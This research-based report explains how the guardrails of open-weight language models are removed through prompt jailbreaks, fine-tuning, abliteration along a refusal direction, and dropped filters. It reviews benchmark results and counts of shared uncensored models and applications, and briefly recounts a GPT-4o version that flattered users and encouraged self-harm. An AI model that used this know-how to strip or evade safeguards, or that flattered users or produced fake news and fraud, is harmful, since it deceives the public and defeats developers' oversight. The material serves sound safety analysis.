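# Removing the guardrails of open language models to make harmful synthetic media

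## What guardrails does an open model have, and which of them stay with a downloaded copy?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to answer written requests. Companies usually train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for a forged news report or help with a crime, and add further checks around the model. These measures are called guardrails. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and people who download a model can weaken or remove some of its guardrails. Altered models can then help produce synthetic media, which is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or changed. Much synthetic media is harmless, but the harmful kinds include fake news, impersonation, fraud and sexual images of real people who never agreed to them.

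### Weights and open release

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. They stay fixed once training stops, and anyone who has the file containing them has a copy of the model.

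An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets the public download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which defines the term, also expects developers to release the training code and either the training data or, where the law prevents sharing it, a full account of what the data contained. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most well-known releases don't meet this standard. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and come without their training code, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They describe seven degrees of access, from models no outsider can use, through chat services and paid connections that let other software use the model, to models published with their data and code and without conditions.

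The difference between open weights and open source hardly matters for guardrails, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it, though it matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know where a model's biases came from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the publication of weights alone as an open release. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open-weight models. It lists several benefits of open release: researchers can inspect a model's insides, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that its maker would never have adapted for them.

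ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the company's own software handles users' requests and the model's responses. With an open-weight model, a person can download the file and run it on a home computer without an internet connection, and the developer cannot see what they ask. In a middle case, a firm can download an open-weight model and sell access to it as a service, with whatever filters the firm chooses to add.

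Small open models run on a laptop, but the largest need considerable hardware and skill, which for now mostly limits them to well-equipped users, as Tse and colleagues observe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability.

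### The layers of protection

The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, sorts safeguards into those inside the model, those that developers build around it, and procedures such as checking who the customers are. Which group a safeguard belongs to largely determines whether it stays with a downloaded copy. Safeguards inside the model do, because they are part of the downloaded file.

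The earliest layer is the choice of training data. A developer can leave out material on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it, which leaves no hidden ability for a user to restore. The Singapore document calls this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the studies so far that filtering works durably when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simpler tendency such as toxic language. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing fake news stories, because the forger supplies the false facts and needs only a model that can write a news story, an ability no developer is going to remove. It works better for images, since a generator that has seen no nudity in training is less able to depict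 it.

Refusal training comes later, when the model can already write. People rate its answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they rated well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so a downloaded copy refuses too. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study, found that unmodified open-weight models complied with only 19.2% of unsafe prompts on average. The prompts mixed election disinformation with requests about crime and evading regulation, so the rate for fake news alone could be quite different.

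Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves. One reads the request before the main model receives it, and another reads the answer before the user does. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against both accidents and misuse, although they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Some developers publish a filter with their open-weight model, but a user who runs the model at home decides whether to run the filter, and Casper and colleagues describe disabling one as trivial. The UK AI Security Institute still considers filters worth publishing because they prevent accidents, they stop people with little technical skill, and honest firms can build them into their products.

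A company that hosts a model can also monitor its use, limit the number of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse and cut off access (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. This loss matters for synthetic media because one invented article looks much like any other piece of writing. Several hundred from one account in an afternoon look like a campaign, but only someone who can see the account can notice the pattern.

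A downloaded copy also loses most labelling. A hosted service can add a watermark (a hidden pattern) or a note of origin to everything it produces, but a local copy can run without either. If a developer has trained a watermark into the weights, further changes to the weights can remove it, according to Tse and colleagues.

The developer of a hosted model can also withdraw a version that proves harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering that file, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had. Licence terms do stay with a downloaded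 copy, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that they give little practical security once the weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a licence that forbade it.

Two technical guardrails reliably stay with a downloaded copy: refusal training and the choice of training data. Tse and colleagues at one point name only safety training as still applying after release, but their chapter on mitigation gives filtered data a leading place.

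### Three meanings of "jailbreak"

People use "jailbreak" for three quite different things, and claims about open models are hard to judge without knowing which one is meant.

A prompt jailbreak is wording that gets an unaltered model to answer something it was trained to refuse. Bengio and colleagues use the term only in this sense. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and local models, and they cite one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public. A company can train its hosted model to resist a new jailbreak and replace the old version for everyone, but a local copy keeps the weaknesses it had when it was downloaded, and its user can keep trying new prompts without being monitored.

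Tampering changes the model itself rather than the wording of a prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines it as altering either the weights or the internal signals that pass through the model while it works. One common form is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "tampering" differently, to mean secret interference with a system during its development.) People using a tampered model no longer need clever wording to get around its guardrails. The model also needs altering only once, because whoever alters it can share the result with people who could not have done the work themselves. Such a model is commonly called "uncensored".

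Fine-tuning can remove guardrails from some closed models too, because some companies sell it as a service. Che and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could "jailbreak" GPT-3.5, a closed model, which also shows how loosely specialists use that word. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it.

The third method is to leave out an external filter, which hardly counts as removing a guardrail. The user runs the model without a program that the company would have run next to it, and doesn't trick or change the model itself.

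These distinctions matter for testing and for remedies. A developer who tests a model only with prompts learns little about what tampering would do to it, and Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering. Better refusal training may help against prompt jailbreaks, but it doesn't restore a missing filter, though it does make the filter less necessary.

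### From a language model to pictures, sound and video

Text is the most direct way to make harmful synthetic media with a language model. A fake article, a set of invented product reviews or a message in someone else's name is synthetic media as soon as the model writes it, so the model's own refusals are a direct obstacle to making it.

For other media, the language model usually plays a supporting role. It can write a script for a separate speech program to read in a cloned voice, or expand a rough idea into a detailed description for an image generator. A refusal is more an inconvenience than a barrier, because a person can write the script or description by hand.

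A language model can also be part of an image or video generator. Many image generators contain a language model, or just the half that reads text, to convert the words of a request into numbers that steer the picture. A part that only converts words doesn't write answers, so it has no refusals to remove. Other systems also use the language model for other tasks. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CogVideoX, a video generator that uses the language model GLM-4 both to polish the user's request and to detect harmful requests. GLM-4 is therefore one of CogVideoX's guardrails, and tampering with it could weaken the check on everything the generator makes.

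Images and video are generated by a different kind of model from a language model, with its own weights. It often has no trained refusals, since a typical image generator produces only pictures and can't write a refusal as a chatbot can. Its safeguards are mainly the choice of training images and the filters around it. Not every deepfake, therefore, can be traced to an uncensored language model. Removing a language model's refusals directly affects the text it writes, but the effect on images and video is less direct and depends on how the system is built.

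### A worked example

Suppose that, the night before a local election, someone wants a false news report saying that one of the candidates has withdrawn. They send the request first to a hosted service that runs every layer of guardrails, which not all services do, and then to an unaltered open-weight model on their own computer.

| Layer | Hosted service | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Present, little use here | Present, little use here |
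| Refusal training | Present | Present |
| Filter on the request | Present | Absent unless the user adds one |
| Filter on the answer | Present | Absent unless the user adds one |
| Account monitoring and bans | Present | Absent |
| Label on the output | Present | Absent unless the user keeps one |
| Later correction by the company | Present | Absent |

The hosted service has seven layers of guardrails, and the local copy has two. Both models can already write a news report, so one of the layers they share does little to prevent fake ones. That leaves about six effective layers in the hosted service and one in the local copy.

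A company that hosts a model can filter requests, but a filter checks wording and can't tell whether a claim is true. It may therefore pass a request for a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, though it would block one for a recipe for explosives. The company still has a record of the request, and it can close the account and change its filters. On the user's own machine, the only guardrail is the model's training to refuse. If the model refuses, the user can reword the request as often as they like, or download a copy in which someone has already removed the refusals, which leaves no working guardrail.

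If the same person wants a fake photograph of the candidate giving a resignation speech, they would use an image generator. A hosted generator can check both the request and the picture, label the picture, and record who asked for it. A local one often has no built-in refusals to get around, so the only guardrail left is its developer's choice of training pictures.

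## Why can refusals be removed, and how well does removal work?

Refusals can be removed because developers add them late in training, when the model already has the skills that the refusals are meant to block. Someone who wants to generate a false report that a candidate has withdrawn can download a model from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

### Refusals come after knowledge

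In a very long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, which teaches it to imitate a news report, a sales letter or a bank's security warning. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It changes how the model responds to a request it recognises as harmful, but it leaves the underlying skill in place. Honest users need that skill too, for example to draft a bank's real letters.

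Removing refusals therefore doesn't require teaching the model about forgery or fraud. It only requires undoing the model's tendency to refuse, which takes much less training than the model needed to learn to write. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one team, using 2024 technology, removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already shown that a little extra training could weaken the refusals of models including Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. This is the experiment in which ten harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5's refusals. Training on harmless instruction data, the kind a firm might use to adapt a chatbot to its own work, also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though to a lesser extent.

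Training a model on harmless examples can also weaken its refusals, even when nobody intends it to. This is probably because ordinary examples nearly always show a model being helpful, so training on them reinforces helping but doesn't reinforce refusing. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own records may weaken the model's guardrails, and won't notice unless it tests for this.

Other researchers have since found both effects in many models. In response, companies that let customers fine-tune closed models began to screen the training data, and researchers then showed that they could disguise harmful data well enough to pass the screening, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe in *TAMPERBENCH*. Nobody can screen the data of a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, so any protection against fine-tuning an open-weight model has to be in the weights before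 release. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences.

### What it means for refusal to be "a direction"

Qi and colleagues showed that refusals are easy to weaken, but they did not show what changes inside the model. Andy Arditi and colleagues explained much of this in their 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

A model represents a request as a long list of numbers, which it updates many times before it writes a word. These lists are the internal signals that tampering can interfere with. Mathematicians treat such a list as a point in space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Real signals contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea.

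Suppose a toy model turns each request into two numbers, which can be plotted on squared paper with the first number measured across and the second measured up. An arrow starts at the centre of the paper and goes 0.6 squares right for every 0.8 squares up. A request's distance along this arrow is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The model refuses whenever that distance is greater than 3.

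| Request | Signal | Distance along the arrow | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a real news report | (4, −3) | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | Answers |
| Invent a false news report | (7, 1) | 4.2 + 0.8 = 5 | Refuses |
| Write a birthday poem | (−4, 3) | −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 | Answers |

The toy model's response depends only on the combination of the two numbers, which the arrow represents. For example, the poem's second number is higher than the false report's, 3 against 1, but the model still writes the poem.

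A second arrow, drawn at right angles to the refusal arrow, represents information unrelated to refusing. The distance along it is 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. Both news requests are at 5 on this arrow and the poem is at −5, so it separates news from poetry. If the toy model stopped registering distance along the refusal arrow, nothing would trigger a refusal of the false report. The model would still register that the request was for news, and could write the story as well as before.

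Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. When they suppressed the signal along one direction in a model's internal activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the model began to refuse harmless ones. Because changing the signal could both reduce and increase refusals, it must help cause them rather than merely accompany them.

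Researchers who study safety training have used this discovery to understand how models work. It also gave people who dislike refusals a way to remove them by permanently altering a model's weights, without the usual further training. They call this abliteration, and Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, describes it as the standard method behind popular uncensored models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face.

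One direction doesn't account for every refusal. When Fafuła gave six sensitive prompts to two models altered in this way, the models still refused up to 17% of the time, while the originals nearly always refused. Six prompts are too few to measure a rate, but some refusals also remain in larger tests. People who sell or share such models often say the change removes refusal and affects nothing else, but Arditi and colleagues' result doesn't support a claim that strong.

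### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

For several years nobody could say whether one model resisted the removal of its refusals better than another, because each group of researchers chose its own models, attacks and way of scoring the answers. Hossain and colleagues, in a project led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, built a common test called TamperBench and presented the results in August 2026.

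They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Some were "base" models, which had been through only the first stage of training. Others had also been trained to follow instructions. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two used fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate the accident that Qi and colleagues had described. Six used fine-tuning on harmful data in different forms. The ninth disturbed the model's internal signals while it was running, without changing its weights. The outcome of an attack depends heavily on its settings, so the team ran an automatic search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most damaging result. The 189 pairings required more than 7,500 trials in total.

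The team discarded any altered model whose score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 10% of its original value. A model that had answered half the questions correctly, for example, could drop to 45% but no further. Without this limit, the search would have favoured models that agree to everything but can do very little. When the team let the search maximise harmfulness alone, one form of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

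An automatic grader scored each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model can average 0.5 on ten requests by giving ten answers that score 0.5 each, or by giving five that score 1 and refusing the rest, so the average is not the percentage of requests the model complied with.

All 21 models failed, including the five specially defended versions, with the most damaging attack on each producing a score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so an attacker would not have needed to know which was best. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, with little loss of ability, which supports Qi and colleagues' finding on a much wider range of models.

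The defended models gained little protection from their extra training. One reached a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the same model without the defence. Another lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, a loss that would put off most developers. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

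Eight billion weights is small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter check, with 30 trials per search, on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion. Under the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, the larger Qwen scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion relative, and the larger Llama scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller one. Two models are too few to establish that larger models are more vulnerable, but these results give no sign that they are more resistant.

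These are worst cases, found through a long search with the right equipment. A hobbyist who tries once with poor settings may get a much weaker result, but once one person succeeds, others can download the altered copy. A more important limit is that the study covers only models that can do a task but refuse, not models whose developers kept the relevant information out of the training data. This limit hardly matters for fake news, because filtering the training data does little to prevent it.

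The University of Waterloo's announcement of the team's work, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, warns of mass disinformation campaigns and sophisticated email scams. TamperBench measured written answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, not either of these harms. Its results are good evidence of whether the guardrail is still there, but poor evidence of how much damage follows if it is removed.

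### The altered models that people download

*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, by the engineering researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj, tested altered models that anyone could already download, rather than models altered for a laboratory experiment. He chose 20 from the 8,608 collections he had found on Hugging Face, covering the main model families and a range of sizes, and compared them with five unmodified models. He gave all 25 models the same 50 prompts. Three were mild attempts at a prompt jailbreak, and the rest were plain requests, because a model without refusals doesn't need to be tricked into answering.

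*Uncensored AI in the Wild* measured compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The altered models averaged 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. An earlier draft gave 74.1% for the altered models. The gap is about 61 points, or 55 using the draft's figure, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of models. The journal published a two-page notice on the paper in January 2026, which is worth checking before citing the exact figures.

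Individual models varied widely around these averages, though. An unmodified model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four unmodified models averaged about 14%. One altered model complied with nearly every prompt. Size explained little of the variation among altered models, and some with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as others with 70 billion. Because the test included only five unmodified models, the averages compare two groups, not each altered model before and after its alteration. They also apply only by analogy to the thousands of other models he found.

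For synthetic media, the results for each subject matter more than the overall average. Tampering raised compliance with requests for harmful instructions, which included scripts for fraudulent messages, from almost nothing to more than 75%. On the misinformation prompts that Sokhansanj based on European rules, the unmodified models already complied about 30% of the time. They also complied unusually often with prompts about hiding a deepfake's artificial origin, which he based on Chinese rules. A person who wants false news gains less from an uncensored model than a person who wants a phishing script, because ordinary models refuse false news less reliably. Compliance rose least on prompts for biased or stereotyped content, perhaps because the people who alter models care less about that kind of refusal.

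A compliance rate depends on what counts as complying and who judges the answers. Sokhansanj counted partial answers together with full ones, so a model that began to help and then stopped was scored as if it had helped. He chose GPT-5 to sort the thousand or so answers after checking several AI models against 300 answers he had labelled himself. GPT-5 agreed with him on whether the tested model had complied 99.7% of the time, while Llama 3.3 agreed only 68.3% of the time. A researcher who used Llama 3.3 without checking it could have reported a very different rate from the same answers.

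### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

The models in these two studies are small enough to run on a good home computer or a single rented machine. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, tested a far larger one, GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware and comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated cyberattacks.

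That range covers three different techniques, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results for each. A false pretext, which is an ordinary prompt jailbreak, worked in 64% of tries. Interfering with the start of the model's reasoning, which a person can do with a local copy but not through Anthropic's paid service, worked in 92%. Abliteration, which alters the weights and is the only one of the three that removes anything from the model, worked in 100%.

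Anthropic's team made 50 tries of each kind. Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true rate could still be about 94%, and the same altered model occasionally refused in a different test. It refused between 2% and 12% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while the original had refused more than 90%. Its results on science questions did not fall. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the release.

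Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, which is a reason to read the comparison with care. Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Outsiders can try only one of the three attacks on Claude, the false pretext, and Claude refused it. The other two need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so those results reflect differences in access more than differences in training. Fasano and colleagues also describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, and the unaltered model refused nine in ten harmful requests when asked directly. The description is accurate if "meaningful" safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, but by that standard all the models in TamperBench lacked them too.

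Removal also worked on GLM-5.3, which, unlike the smaller models, is strong enough to build working cyberattacks. It cost little enough for a small criminal group to afford and caused no measured loss of scientific ability. The test provides no direct evidence about fake articles or cloned voices, for which a much smaller model is usually good enough.

### What else changes when refusals go

If refusal were completely separate from a model's other behaviour, as in the toy example, removing it would change nothing else. Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher in Poland, tested this in a July 2026 draft by giving models a task unrelated to refusing. He runs a simulated investment fund in which a language model, acting as research director, predicts each week whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange will rise or fall. He compared two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's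 Qwen3, with uncensored versions of each made by the same third party. Every model saw the same evidence for 60 companies over 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

He chose the task of predicting a share price a week ahead because it is close to guessing. No model had any real skill at it, so a consistent difference between an original model and its altered version would reflect inclination rather than ability. The original models also never refused the task, so removing their refusals should have changed nothing.

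The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. This is Fafuła's firmest result because he registered the hypothesis before collecting the data. The altered models also wrote longer justifications. When he required them to argue against their own decisions, they used fewer words expressing uncertainty than the originals did. Qwen's rate fell from 3.5 to about 1.3 per hundred words.

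Removing refusals did not consistently raise the models' stated confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered Qwen's stated confidence was 0.109 higher than the original's, while the altered Gemma's was 0.008 lower. Stated confidence also did not reflect how stable a model's predictions were. The altered Gemma expressed more doubt than the original but changed its prediction no more often when asked again.

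These findings come from one task, two model families and one supplier of altered models, and another supplier's versions could behave differently. Fafuła chose the list of uncertainty words after the run had begun, so the finding about uncertainty is weaker than the one about optimism. He also reports that the altered Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, so he discarded those results and collected them again. An earlier pilot had shown a striking loss of doubt, but he found that much of it came from differences in how the two versions had been compressed. Anyone who downloads an altered model may also be getting changes like these without knowing it.

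A bias towards optimism about share prices makes no difference to someone who wants one fake article, but it matters more to someone who picks an uncensored model because it refuses less and then lets it make financial or other decisions. That model's leanings differ from the original's, so the original's test results are a poor guide to how it will behave.

### What a compliance rate shows

A compliance rate measures how often a model tries to help with harmful requests, but not how good that help is. Hossain and colleagues found an example of this difference before they had tampered with any models. The base version of a Mistral model scored 0.31 for harmfulness, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. The base version scored lower because it was bad at following instructions of any kind, including harmful ones, rather than because it was more careful.

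In an invented example, a tester sends 200 requests for fraudulent messages and false news reports to an original model and to a carefully altered copy. The copy answers 180, a compliance rate of 90%, but 30 of those answers go off topic or stop halfway. Another 42 contain mistakes that would give the fraud away, such as the wrong name for a bank's department or a polling day that has already passed. The remaining 108, or 54% of the 200 requests, are accurate where they need to be and good enough to use.

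The copy has therefore given useful help with 108 of 200 requests, or 54%, which is the compliance rate multiplied by the share of answers that are usable (0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54). The table adds a third model, altered so crudely that it complies with almost every request but has lost much of its ability.

| | Original | Careful alteration | Crude alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, out of 200 | 40 | 180 | 196 |
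| Compliance rate | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| Usable answers | 36 | 108 | 49 |
| Usable answers as a share of requests | 18% | 54% | 24.5% |

The crudely altered model is the most dangerous of the three by compliance rate, but it gives usable answers less than half as often as the carefully altered one and only slightly more often than the original. The careful alteration raised the compliance rate four and a half times and tripled the rate of usable answers, which is a smaller increase but still a serious one.

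TamperBench addresses this problem by grading the quality of answers and excluding badly damaged models, but neither fully solves it. The graders are themselves AI models, and they give higher marks to answers that look convincing. Hossain and colleagues compared their main measure of harmfulness with three others and found only moderate agreement, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A model that looks very unsafe on one measure may therefore look only fairly unsafe on another.

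A compliance rate overstates the danger more for some requests than for others. One wrong step can ruin a cyberattack, so many answers that count as compliance will be useless to an attacker. A false news report only has to read like news, and the person asking for it already knows which lie they want to tell. They can correct a wrong name in seconds and ask for another draft if the first is clumsy. Nearly every answer will be usable, even from a small model that has lost some of its knowledge, so for short pieces of text the compliance rate is probably close to the rate of useful help.

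## Who makes and shares uncensored models, and why do takedowns fail?

Most people who use an uncensored model download a copy that somebody else has altered, and often one that another person has then compressed to fit on a home computer. A takedown removes files from one place, so its effect depends on how many copies exist elsewhere.

### From the developer to the user

A developer such as Meta or Alibaba publishes an open-weight model with its refusals in place. A producer removes the refusals and uploads the altered model to a model host, a site from which anyone can download it. A copier then compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which loses some accuracy but makes the file much smaller. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 4 after strong compression, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Finally, a programmer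 can build the model into an application such as a chatbot, whose users may never learn which model they are talking to.

Ordinary models spread the same way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to models fine-tuned from other models, and 7% to models altered at least twice. Someone who makes compressed copies of thousands of models may treat an uncensored one like any other.

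### What 10a Labs counted

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* is the most detailed survey of shared uncensored models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, that tend to mark such models, and reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published. The search covered uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them, and about 30% were false alarms. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of uncensored models with other models, and 178 collections of harmful training data.

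At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had published copies, but three of those accounts had published 52% of the copies. The largest of the three runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also made compressed copies. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and copiers coordinate, and copiers can work from whatever producers put online.

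Original models had about 2.4 compressed copies each on average, but those from popular producers had far more. Other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two copies each.

Production jumped in November 2025, when people began using a free program that removes refusals automatically. Before that, the quickest methods required some knowledge of how a language model works inside. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half, so about 44% of the originals found in the search date from that later period. The number of producers grew from about 640 to 1,055.

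Automation probably doesn't explain the whole jump. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the program, since the method is unknown for 21% of originals. People who used the program were also more likely to keep making models. About half made only one, compared with roughly 70% to 75% of those who relied on fine-tuning.

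### The applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each. A total of 110 applications, including chatbots and cybersecurity tools, mentioned a link to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use a model by chatting with it.

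The study classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that depends on missing guardrails. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. It had no class for harmless applications, so a program that summarises a law firm's confidential files would count as ambiguous if it ran on an uncensored model.

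New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to a second hosting site that makes compressed models very easy to install. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that site, and those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Of all the applications, 30% use one family of uncensored models, which the second site offers by default. A surge in new models can't have started the rise, because it began before the automatic removal program appeared.

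The 25% is the least reliable figure in the study. One AI model did the sorting in a single pass, nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. In a smaller study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security specialists reviewed GitHub applications by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 of these (6%) malicious, all for explicit role-play or storytelling. That work ended about eight months earlier and used different categories, so the two shares are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to make "a quarter are malicious" a poor headline finding.

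Both studies also looked for applications on public pages, and a fraud ring has little reason to publish its code. More than 411 malicious applications could therefore be in use, even if their share on GitHub is lower than 25%. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so 10a Labs probably missed many applications in Chinese and Japanese.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because researchers count different things. The simplest method is to search Hugging Face for a label. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public reported more than 6,000 models labelled as abliterated, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July, using three labels. The newest figure comes from a weaker source, a French web designer's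 blog. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, found 8,159 models carrying the word "abliterated".

| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, inferred from their ancestry | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Collections matching any of 18 search terms, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
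| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled with one removal method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models carrying one label | 8,159 |

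A label search misses any uncensored model whose maker left the label off. To find these models, Lin and colleagues traced 17,104 models to the older models and training data behind them. They then trained a program on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known to have guardrails, and used it to classify the rest. For example, a model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on a collection of harmful text is probably uncensored, whatever its name.

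Their total is high partly because their definition includes models that never had guardrails. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary first-stage model that a well-known company released without safety measures. The list also includes 8,647 compressed copies. Without those, 2,951 models remain, much closer to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, although the two studies cover different periods. Only 548 entries were produced directly by abliteration, the method in NPR's count.

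All these figures count website listings, and two listings can contain the same model. The evidence for rapid growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular total, because NPR's comparison with 2024 and 10a Labs' monthly figures both show a steep rise.

### Why people make and use them

Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computer, so evidence about motives comes from interviews, applications and the descriptions that producers write. Lin and colleagues searched those descriptions for stated purposes. The largest group, about 44% of the models, was described as offering uncensored content in general. The descriptions listed explicit role-play for 3,446 models, explicit stories for 2,369, programming for 807, attacking computer systems for 413, and medicine and anatomy for 390. Some models appeared in several groups.

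Lin and colleagues call all of these "malicious functionalities", but that label is too broad. Sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries, and a nurse may have a good reason to ask about a fatal dose. Lin and colleagues observe that medical and programming questions often touch on sensitive knowledge, so ordinary models are more likely to refuse them. These models can also refuse to help a novelist write a convincing murderer.

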